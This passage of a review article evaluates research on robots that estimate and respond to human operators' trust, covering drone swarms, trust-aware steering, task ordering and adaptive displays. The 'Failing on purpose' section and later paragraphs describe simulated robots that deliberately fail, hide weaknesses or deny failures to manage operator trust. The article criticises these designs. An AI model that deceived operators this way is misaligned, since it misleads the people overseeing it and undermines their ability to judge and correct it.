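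The result is some evidence that people trust a swarm more when it flies better. It doesn't support the trust signal itself, because people should have trusted the swarm just as much under any other algorithm that produced the same flight paths.

### Later versions

In 2020, Yijiang Pang and Rui Liu, who was first author on both 2019 papers, moved the method to a simulator with more realistic physics and gave the swarm several tasks in a row. They were now concerned that errors would accumulate from one task to the next. In both papers from that year, six drones flew between targets on a 50-by-50-metre map. A motor fault limited one drone (two in some runs of the first paper) to 40% or 70% of normal speed and pushed it sideways. Only a leader received the destination, so the others depended on their neighbours for directions.

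*Trust-Aware Emergency Response for A Resilient Human-Swarm Cooperative System* (Pang and Liu, 2020) reports how far off course the swarm flew. In the first scenario, the correct heading was 43°. With plain averaging, the swarm flew at 3° and ended 20.6 m from its target, while with Trust-R it flew at 46° and ended 2.0 m away. In the second scenario, which involved an emergency, Trust-R reduced the heading error from 19° to 4° and the final distance to the target from 9.8 m to 3.2 m.

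A 2024 version used three flights like those in the February 2020 paper, with one failed drone. In all three versions, people online rated videos from 1 ("completely distrust") to 5 ("completely trust").

| Version | Flight | Average trust, faulty | Average trust, repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2020 | To the first target | 3.3 | 3.6 |
| February 2020 | To the second target | 1.8 | 4.1 |
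| February 2020 | Emergency | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| June 2020 | Change of task | 1.94 | 3.83 |
| June 2020 | Emergency | 2.18 | 4.08 |
| 2024 | To the first target | 3.34 | 3.53 |
| 2024 | To the second target | 1.83 | 4.18 |
| 2024 | Emergency | 2.00 | 4.22 |

Both 2020 papers label these figures as medians in their tables but as means in the text. They must be means, because the median of whole-number ratings is always a whole number or ends in .5.

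These three results are probably not independent. The averages from February 2020 and 2024 are almost identical. The June 2020 and 2024 versions link to the same questionnaire, and each has 50 usable responses, although the 2024 version mentions 145 volunteers. The ratings may overlap, so it is safer to treat all three as one body of evidence that Trust-R makes a simulated swarm look more trustworthy.

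In the first flight, repair made almost no difference to trust. Pang and Liu explain that the errors had not yet accumulated enough for people to notice them. In the February 2020 study, participants' judgements of whether a fault was affecting the swarm were correct 55% of the time in the first flight, 96% in the second and 89% in the third. A live operator might therefore send no signal at the stage when one could prevent the most damage.

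The 2020 papers describe a larger role for the operator than the operator had in practice under the 2019 method. In the February version, the operator's trust score for each robot is the basic input to the swarm's behaviour. The June version instead takes its trust levels from an earlier study of human trust. But in both studies, participants rated finished recordings, so their ratings could not affect the flight. The 2024 version still used the same levels of 1, 0.5 and 0.

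### Could an operator pick out the right robot?

Trust-R requires information about which robots have failed, and people were poor at singling them out. In the June 2020 study, Pang and Liu found that 51% of participants in the first scenario identified the group of robots around the failed one, but only 11% identified the failed robot directly. In the 2024 version, most people who noticed a fault in the second flight named the failed drone. Only 23% named it without also naming a healthy one.

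The effect of such errors depends on whether the accused robots include the failed one. In this example, six robots are within 4 m of one another. Five fly at 1.0 m/s, and the failed one flies at 0.3 m/s. The table shows the speed, after one update, of a healthy robot that the operator has not accused.

| Robots the operator marks as failed | Speed after one update |
| --- | --- |
| None (plain averaging) | 0.88 m/s |
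| The failed robot | 0.97 m/s |
| The failed robot and two healthy ones | 0.96 m/s |
| One healthy robot instead of the failed one | 0.87 m/s |

Marking a whole neighbourhood as untrusted reduces speed very little, provided that it contains the failed robot. Marking only the wrong robot is slightly worse than sending no signal. The interface should therefore let the operator mark an area of the swarm, since people seem to recognise the right area more often than the right robot. Healthy robots in that area could still lose contact, so the swarm would need to check them and restore their links quickly.

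No published experiment appears to have tested this loop with a live operator whose signals change the swarm's flight on the screen. In 2021, Jia listed user studies as future work, including how severe a fault must be before people intervene in a swarm that is healing itself. The 2024 version also leaves measuring operators' trust levels and thresholds for later. In the February 2020 paper, Pang and Liu say their final goal is a learning algorithm that would judge the robots in place of the human supervisor, so the swarm would no longer need the operator's signal.

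## What a robot can do when trust falls

Trust-R responds to lost trust by changing how much each robot copies its neighbours. A robot that works alone has to change its own behaviour instead, or what it shows the operator. It has five main options:

- It can adjust to the operator's corrections, by learning to steer as they do.
- It can act more cautiously, for example by slowing down.
- It can hand over control. Naderi and colleagues suggest that after repeated errors a robot should ask a person for confirmation or switch to a safer fallback.
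- It can explain more, by showing the evidence behind a recommendation.
- It can choose tasks that rebuild trust before it attempts ones that the operator might stop.

The best response depends on why trust fell and on who the operator is. A robot that steers badly can learn from corrections, but one that the operator wrongly distrusts has nothing to correct and needs to show what it can do. In Naderi and colleagues' study, optimistic participants accepted single errors and were largely indifferent to apologies, while pessimistic ones cared most about seeing the robot correct itself.

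### Learning from the operator's corrections

The "trust-seeking robots" in Xu's 2016 thesis, supervised by Gregory Dudek, combine the first two options. Their settings control how sharply they turn and how they pick out a boundary, such as a road or a coastline, in the camera image.

APEX (Adaptive Parameter Exploration) changes these settings while the operator is steering. It works as follows:

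1. It stores the latest camera images together with the operator's steering commands.
2. Several searches run in parallel, each with its own candidate settings. For each candidate, APEX calculates how the robot would have steered and takes the average squared difference from the operator's commands as the cost.
3. It adds this cost to a discounted total of that search's earlier costs: total = γ × previous total + new cost. With γ between 0 and 1, past performance counts, so the robot is less likely to jump between candidates.
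4. It picks the candidate with the lowest total and moves the robot's numerical settings part of the way: new setting = old setting + α × (candidate − old setting).

In the later drone study, α was 0.2 and the robot processed ten images per second. If the best candidate stayed the same, a setting would move about 89% of the way to it in one second. When the operator lets go, the robot keeps its new settings.

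Xu tested two versions of APEX with 15 roboticists and a simulated drone. The same people also steered entirely by hand and used a robot with fixed settings tuned by an expert. One APEX version ranked first overall and the tuned robot second, but the APEX and tuned robots did not differ significantly. APEX did better than the tuned robot along a curvy coastline but worse along a highway and a forest path. APEX therefore seems most useful when conditions change, or when no expert is available to tune the robot.

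APEX doesn't estimate trust. It relies on the assumptions that operators take over because the robot is performing poorly and that they steer correctly, and either can be wrong. When four roboticists tried APEX in a self-driving vehicle, some took over as they approached a watery ditch, although the vehicle had been tracking the road consistently. Xu counts these takeovers as a benefit because they give the robot more examples to learn from. But if a nervous operator swings too wide around the ditch, APEX will adjust the robot to do the same.

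### Slowing down after a loss of trust

The second part, TACtiC (Trust-Aware Conservative Control), makes the robot move more slowly and steer more smoothly when its estimate of the operator's trust drops. Xu expected the slower movement to look hesitant and so prompt the operator to help, and the smoother steering to reduce the jerks that a poor camera image can cause.

TACtiC uses trust estimates from OPTIMo, the model described earlier, which updates them every three seconds. It compares the latest estimate with the highest of the previous five if trust has fallen, or with the lowest if trust has risen. The robot becomes cautious when the fall passes one threshold and returns to normal when a rise passes another.

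The software sets each operator's thresholds for when the robot becomes cautious and when it returns to normal. For the first, it finds the largest fall in trust during each of the operator's takeovers in training and uses the median, so the robot becomes cautious when trust has fallen about as much as it did in a typical takeover. The software bases the threshold for returning to normal on how much trust rose between a takeover and the operator's next press of the "trust gained" button.

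For the participant whose OPTIMo values appeared earlier, the thresholds might be a fall of 0.025 and a rise of 0.020. If the operator does nothing, expected trust falls by 0.012, 0.021 and then 0.030 over the first nine seconds of a failure, so the robot becomes cautious at that point. Once it works properly again, it takes another nine seconds to return to normal.

This trigger can miss a slow decline in trust, which a gradually deteriorating sensor might cause. If trust, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.004 every three seconds, it would never fall by more than 0.020 within the 15-second window. The operator's trust could then fall by 0.4 in five minutes without making the robot cautious.

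Xu compared two levels of caution in a study with 46 people, mostly graduate students. The mildly cautious robot cut its speed to 80% and took half a second to make 63% of a requested change in steering. The strongly cautious robot cut its speed to 60% and took one second to make the same share of the change. A third robot had APEX but no TACtiC. Each participant first completed five sessions to train their own trust model, then worked with the three robots in varying order, without knowing which was which.

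Xu ranked the robots on two pairs of measures. The mild version came first on both:

| Measures | Did the rankings differ? | Ranked last |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Area covered and share of time under manual control | Weakly (p = 0.061) | APEX only |
| Perceived collaboration and trust | Yes (p = 0.003) | Strong caution |

Xu concludes that the study supports the hypotheses that mild caution improves results and that people prefer it. The evidence that it improves results is weaker than Xu's conclusion suggests, because the p-value is above the usual threshold of 0.05. None of the four measures showed a significant difference in size when Xu examined it separately.

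The study also doesn't show that the robot needed to estimate trust. Several participants praised the cautious robots for following the coastline smoothly instead of turning into every small inlet. The steering filter would smooth the robot's path regardless of what switched it on. To isolate the value of the trust estimate, Xu would have needed to test a robot that became equally cautious after detecting its own failures, or at random times.

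Twelve of the participants later rode in a self-driving all-terrain vehicle on a 1 km gravel course at the Canadian Space Agency. They supervised the mild version and the APEX-only version from the passenger seat. With mild caution, they finished somewhat faster on average and rated trust and collaboration higher, but took over about as often. The rankings did not differ significantly for either pair of measures (p = 0.56 and p = 0.25), so this trial adds little to the drone study.

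The vehicle trial also had a design problem. Xu's software treated a request to slow down as a report of lost trust, because the two had occurred together in preliminary tests. A passenger who asked to slow down for a narrow bridge could therefore make the vehicle slow down further, even if their trust had not changed.

### Choosing tasks that build trust

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) present the trust-POMDP, a method that lets a robot plan for how its actions will affect a person's trust. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a way of planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust.

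In their experiments, a robot arm and a person cleared three plastic bottles, a fish can and a wine glass from a table. The model has four main parts:

- The state consists of the objects still on the table, which the robot can observe, and the person's trust from 1 to 7, which it cannot.
- The robot's action is to reach for one of the objects. The person then either lets it continue or intervenes and takes the object.
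- The reward depends on the object and the result, as the table shows.
- Trust tends to rise after the robot succeeds, fall after it fails, and stay the same or fall slightly after an intervention. Chen and colleagues estimated these changes from the trust ratings of 222 people who watched videos of the robot.

| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person intervenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
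| Bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 |

The model assumes that higher trust makes people more confident that the robot will succeed with an object. If b is that confidence, the probability that they let the robot continue is:

probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−v)), where v = b × reward for success + (1 − b) × reward for failure

If someone thinks the robot has a 60% chance of picking up the glass, v is −1.8 and they will let the robot continue only 14% of the time. At 90% confidence, v is +1.8 and they will let it continue 86% of the time. For a bottle, the same rise in confidence increases the chance that they let it continue only from 65% to 71%. A robot that people don't yet trust should therefore start with the bottles, which they will probably let it take, before the glass.

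Chen and colleagues compared this plan with a "myopic" one that ignored trust and took the glass first because it had the highest reward. In the online experiment, 201 people made their choices while watching recorded videos. Another 20 people worked with the real robot. The robot succeeded whenever people let it continue.

| Experiment | Fewer interventions on the can | Fewer interventions on the glass | Difference in total reward |
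| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Online, 201 people | 54% | 31% | p = 0.006 |
| Real robot, 20 people | 100% | 71% | p = 0.004 |

This is good evidence that the order of tasks matters, but weaker evidence that the robot has to keep estimating trust, because a fixed rule of taking the safest objects first would have produced much the same order. Average trust also changed in a similar way under both plans. Chen and colleagues suggest that succeeding early with the can or the glass raised trust more than succeeding later, and that this offset the effect of the extra interventions in the myopic condition.

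Building trust was right here because the robot never failed. The model assumes that the robot's abilities stay constant, which is a serious limitation when its performance degrades. Suppose a worn gripper now drops half of all glasses, but the robot still plans as if it never drops any. It would use the bottles to build trust and then reach for the glass, although letting it try would now lose 3 points on average. The plan would lead people to trust the robot just when they should intervene.

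### Failing on purpose

Chen and colleagues also considered a robot that people trust too much. They gave it a 90% chance of dropping the glass, so letting it try would lose 7.8 points on average. The robot's best plan was to reach for the glass first, when trust was lowest and the person was most likely to intervene.

The robot was then allowed to fail on purpose, and the reward for a bottle was lowered to 0.3, so dropping all three would lose only 0.9 points. Under the new plan, the robot started with the can to test the person's trust. If the person let the robot take it, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles to lower that trust before reaching for the glass. If the person intervened, trust was already low, and the robot went on without failing deliberately.

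Chen and colleagues explain that the robot's goal is the team's performance, and that maximising trust can harm it. The arm also couldn't speak to warn people about the glass. In 10,000 simulated runs, the plan averaged −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust.

Participants never saw these deliberate failures, though the paper's abstract could give the impression that they did. The robot always succeeded in both experiments. The simulated people behaved exactly as the model predicts, so the result doesn't show whether a few dropped bottles would make a real person protect the glass.

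The comparison also leaves out the honest alternative of leaving the glass to the person, because the robot had to reach for every object eventually. If it could have left the glass, it would have scored between 0 and 2.9 points, depending on how often people intervened on the other objects, and even 0 is better than −1.36. The robot could use a light or a recorded message to tell the person that the glass is left for them, so the arm wouldn't need to speak.

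Deliberate failure also misleads the operator. The robot can handle bottles reliably, but someone who sees it drop three will conclude that it can't. Their overall trust in the robot may become more appropriate while their trust in its handling of bottles becomes much too low. The model can't represent this harm because it uses a single level of trust across all tasks, a limit that Chen and colleagues acknowledge. In a workplace, the operator might also send a working robot for repair.

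If operators find out about the deception, they have a reason to doubt all of the robot's later failures and successes. Chen and colleagues assume that people won't expect the robot to deceive them, but using the method could make that assumption false. The earlier finding on deliberate violations suggests the damage would be hard to undo, because explanations restored people's view of a partner's ability but not of its integrity.

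Deliberate failures could be defended as a kind of safety drill, in which a trainer introduces a fault to keep operators alert. Operators usually know that drills happen, and someone tells them afterwards which fault was artificial. A robot that disclosed its deliberate failures in the same way would avoid most of the deception. But if the robot can communicate in any other way, there seems to be little reason for it to fail on purpose instead of saying what it can't do.

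### Showing more or less information

In *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) changed only what the robot showed people. Participants in their online task searched 15 buildings per mission for gunmen and chose light or heavy armour before entering each one. Searching took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added 20 seconds. A robot inspected each building first, and its recommendation was right 70% of the time.

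At low transparency, participants saw only the robot's report and recommendation. Medium transparency added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected, and high transparency also added seven thermal images from inside the building.

Gunmen were present in half of the buildings. When the robot recommended light armour, there was still a 30% chance of gunmen, so following the advice added 9 seconds on average (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), while heavy armour always added 7. Someone who saw only the recommendation should therefore have worn heavy armour every time. Studying the images could show when light armour was safe, but it took time.

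Akash and colleagues modelled each participant as having either high or low trust and either high or low workload, using data from 196 people. Their controller worked as follows:

1. After each building, it checked whether the participant had followed the advice and how long they had taken to decide.
2. It used these observations to update the probability of each combination of trust and workload. Agreement suggested high trust, and slow decisions suggested high workload.
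3. For the next building, it chose the display with the best expected result, based on the robot's new recommendation and whether its last one had been right.

The designer sets a weight, ζ, for how much good armour decisions matter compared with quick ones. At ζ = 0.50, the controller never showed the thermal images. At 0.91 and 0.95, it showed them when trust was very likely to be high, so that people would check the advice before following it. This controller responds to excessive trust as well as low trust. In most situations, the images were the display most likely to turn high trust into low trust, which was often the right result because the robot was wrong 30% of the time.

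Akash and colleagues tested the controller in two further online studies, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions. On both measures, it performed between fixed high and fixed low transparency. With ζ = 0.91, people made better armour decisions than with fixed medium transparency but took longer.

This shows that a designer can use the controller to trade accuracy against speed, but not that adapting to trust improved the tradeoff. A display that switched at random between medium and high transparency might also have given intermediate results. Both measures are in seconds, so equal weights would correspond to total time, which participants were trying to minimize. The higher weights therefore make sense only if injuries matter more than the 20 seconds they add in the game.

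Another problem is that the model's trust state is almost the same as reliance. People in the low-trust state rejected the advice 99.7% of the time, and people in the high-trust state followed it 97.9% of the time.

The model also assumes that trust and workload don't affect each other directly, which Akash and colleagues admit may be wrong. Akash's *Reimagining Human-Machine Interactions Through Trust-Based Feedback* analyses how the two interact.

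### Is lost trust a good reason to change?

Of these designs, TACtiC relies most on the assumption that a robot should behave differently when it loses the operator's trust. That is reasonable if the operator has noticed something the robot has missed. Xu's drone recorded a failure when it could not detect a boundary, so it could follow the wrong road perfectly without recording one. A drop in trust might then be its only warning. Slowing down would give the operator more time to take over, though it would not put the drone on the right road.

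The operator may also be wrong to distrust the robot. Xu saw several participants keep taking over from a robot that was tracking excellently. If such a robot slowed down for a quarter of its route, the trip would take about 6% longer with mild caution and 17% longer with strong caution, and it would be no safer if nothing was wrong.

Caution can also reduce trust. The strongly cautious drone was the least trusted of the three, even though people found it more collaborative than the one with only APEX. Many complained about its slow speed and delayed reactions. If an operator presses "trust lost" because the robot is too slow, the signal can lead TACtiC to keep it slow. Asking the operator why trust fell would avoid this loop.

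A robot whose goal is to be trusted has an incentive to manage how people see it. None of the three designs rewards trust directly, but Chen and colleagues simulated a robot that planned to maximise trust. It reached for the glass first, partly because the person was then most likely to intervene and so wouldn't see the robot drop it. This protected trust by hiding the robot's weakness, but the robot scored worse than when it planned for performance.

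The same problem could arise with messages. Mangalindan and colleagues intend to use their hospital delivery model to find the best policy for managing trust. If that policy aimed only to keep trust high, then by their estimates the robot would do best to deny a failure whenever trust was still high. Rewarding successful deliveries instead would weaken the incentive to deny failures, because misplaced trust leads to failed deliveries.

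Xu has suggested that robots could persuade people to stop intervening unnecessarily, perhaps through asymmetric dominance, in which adding a clearly worse option makes another look better. This might save work if the robot is performing well. But it would change the operator's choice without giving them evidence about the robot, and a robot that misjudged its performance could discourage an intervention it needed. Showing the operator the robot's recent record would be safer.

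### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

Recent experiments with live participants test parts of this loop. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (July 2026) comes closest to the designs above because the machine changes how it acts over repeated encounters. Participants drove one vehicle with a steering wheel and pedals while an autonomous vehicle merged. Each person completed 20 merges with each of three controllers and rated their trust, their comfort and how well they could anticipate the autonomous vehicle.

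Of the three controllers, one favoured trust, one favoured influence over the human driver, and the third adapted the balance between them. The hypothesis was that the adaptive controller could influence drivers when necessary without reducing their trust or comfort. The experiment is a useful test of the conflict between gaining trust and getting a task done, but it provides little evidence about when an operator would take control, because participants drove their own vehicle and did not supervise the autonomous one.

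*CRiDiT* (September 2026) deals with calibration more directly. Fifteen people used a chatbot whose interface showed a score for the system's trustworthiness, an estimate of the user's trust and the gap between them, and could also show a warning. This is close to Akash and colleagues' approach, except that the user sees the trust estimate. A hidden experimenter intervened during the sessions, so the study did not test a fully automatic system.

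Heron (2026), in *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, used a mobile robot that ran without a hidden operator. In one condition, the robot offered help and adapted its dialogue to its estimate of how the interaction was going. In the other, it only responded when prompted. Heron concludes that trust depends on how the interaction unfolds, within limits set by how well the person and the robot can communicate. The robot did not act on an estimate of trust, so this pilot study tests responsive behaviour in general.

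Mangalindan and colleagues have proposed a more direct test, in which their model would estimate people's trust during the task and choose the robot's response. The older studies by Xu, Chen and Akash remain the stronger evidence on robots and decision aids that act on estimated trust. No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have taken robots whose performance really degrades and compared one that responds to its supervisor's falling trust with one that responds only to its own errors.
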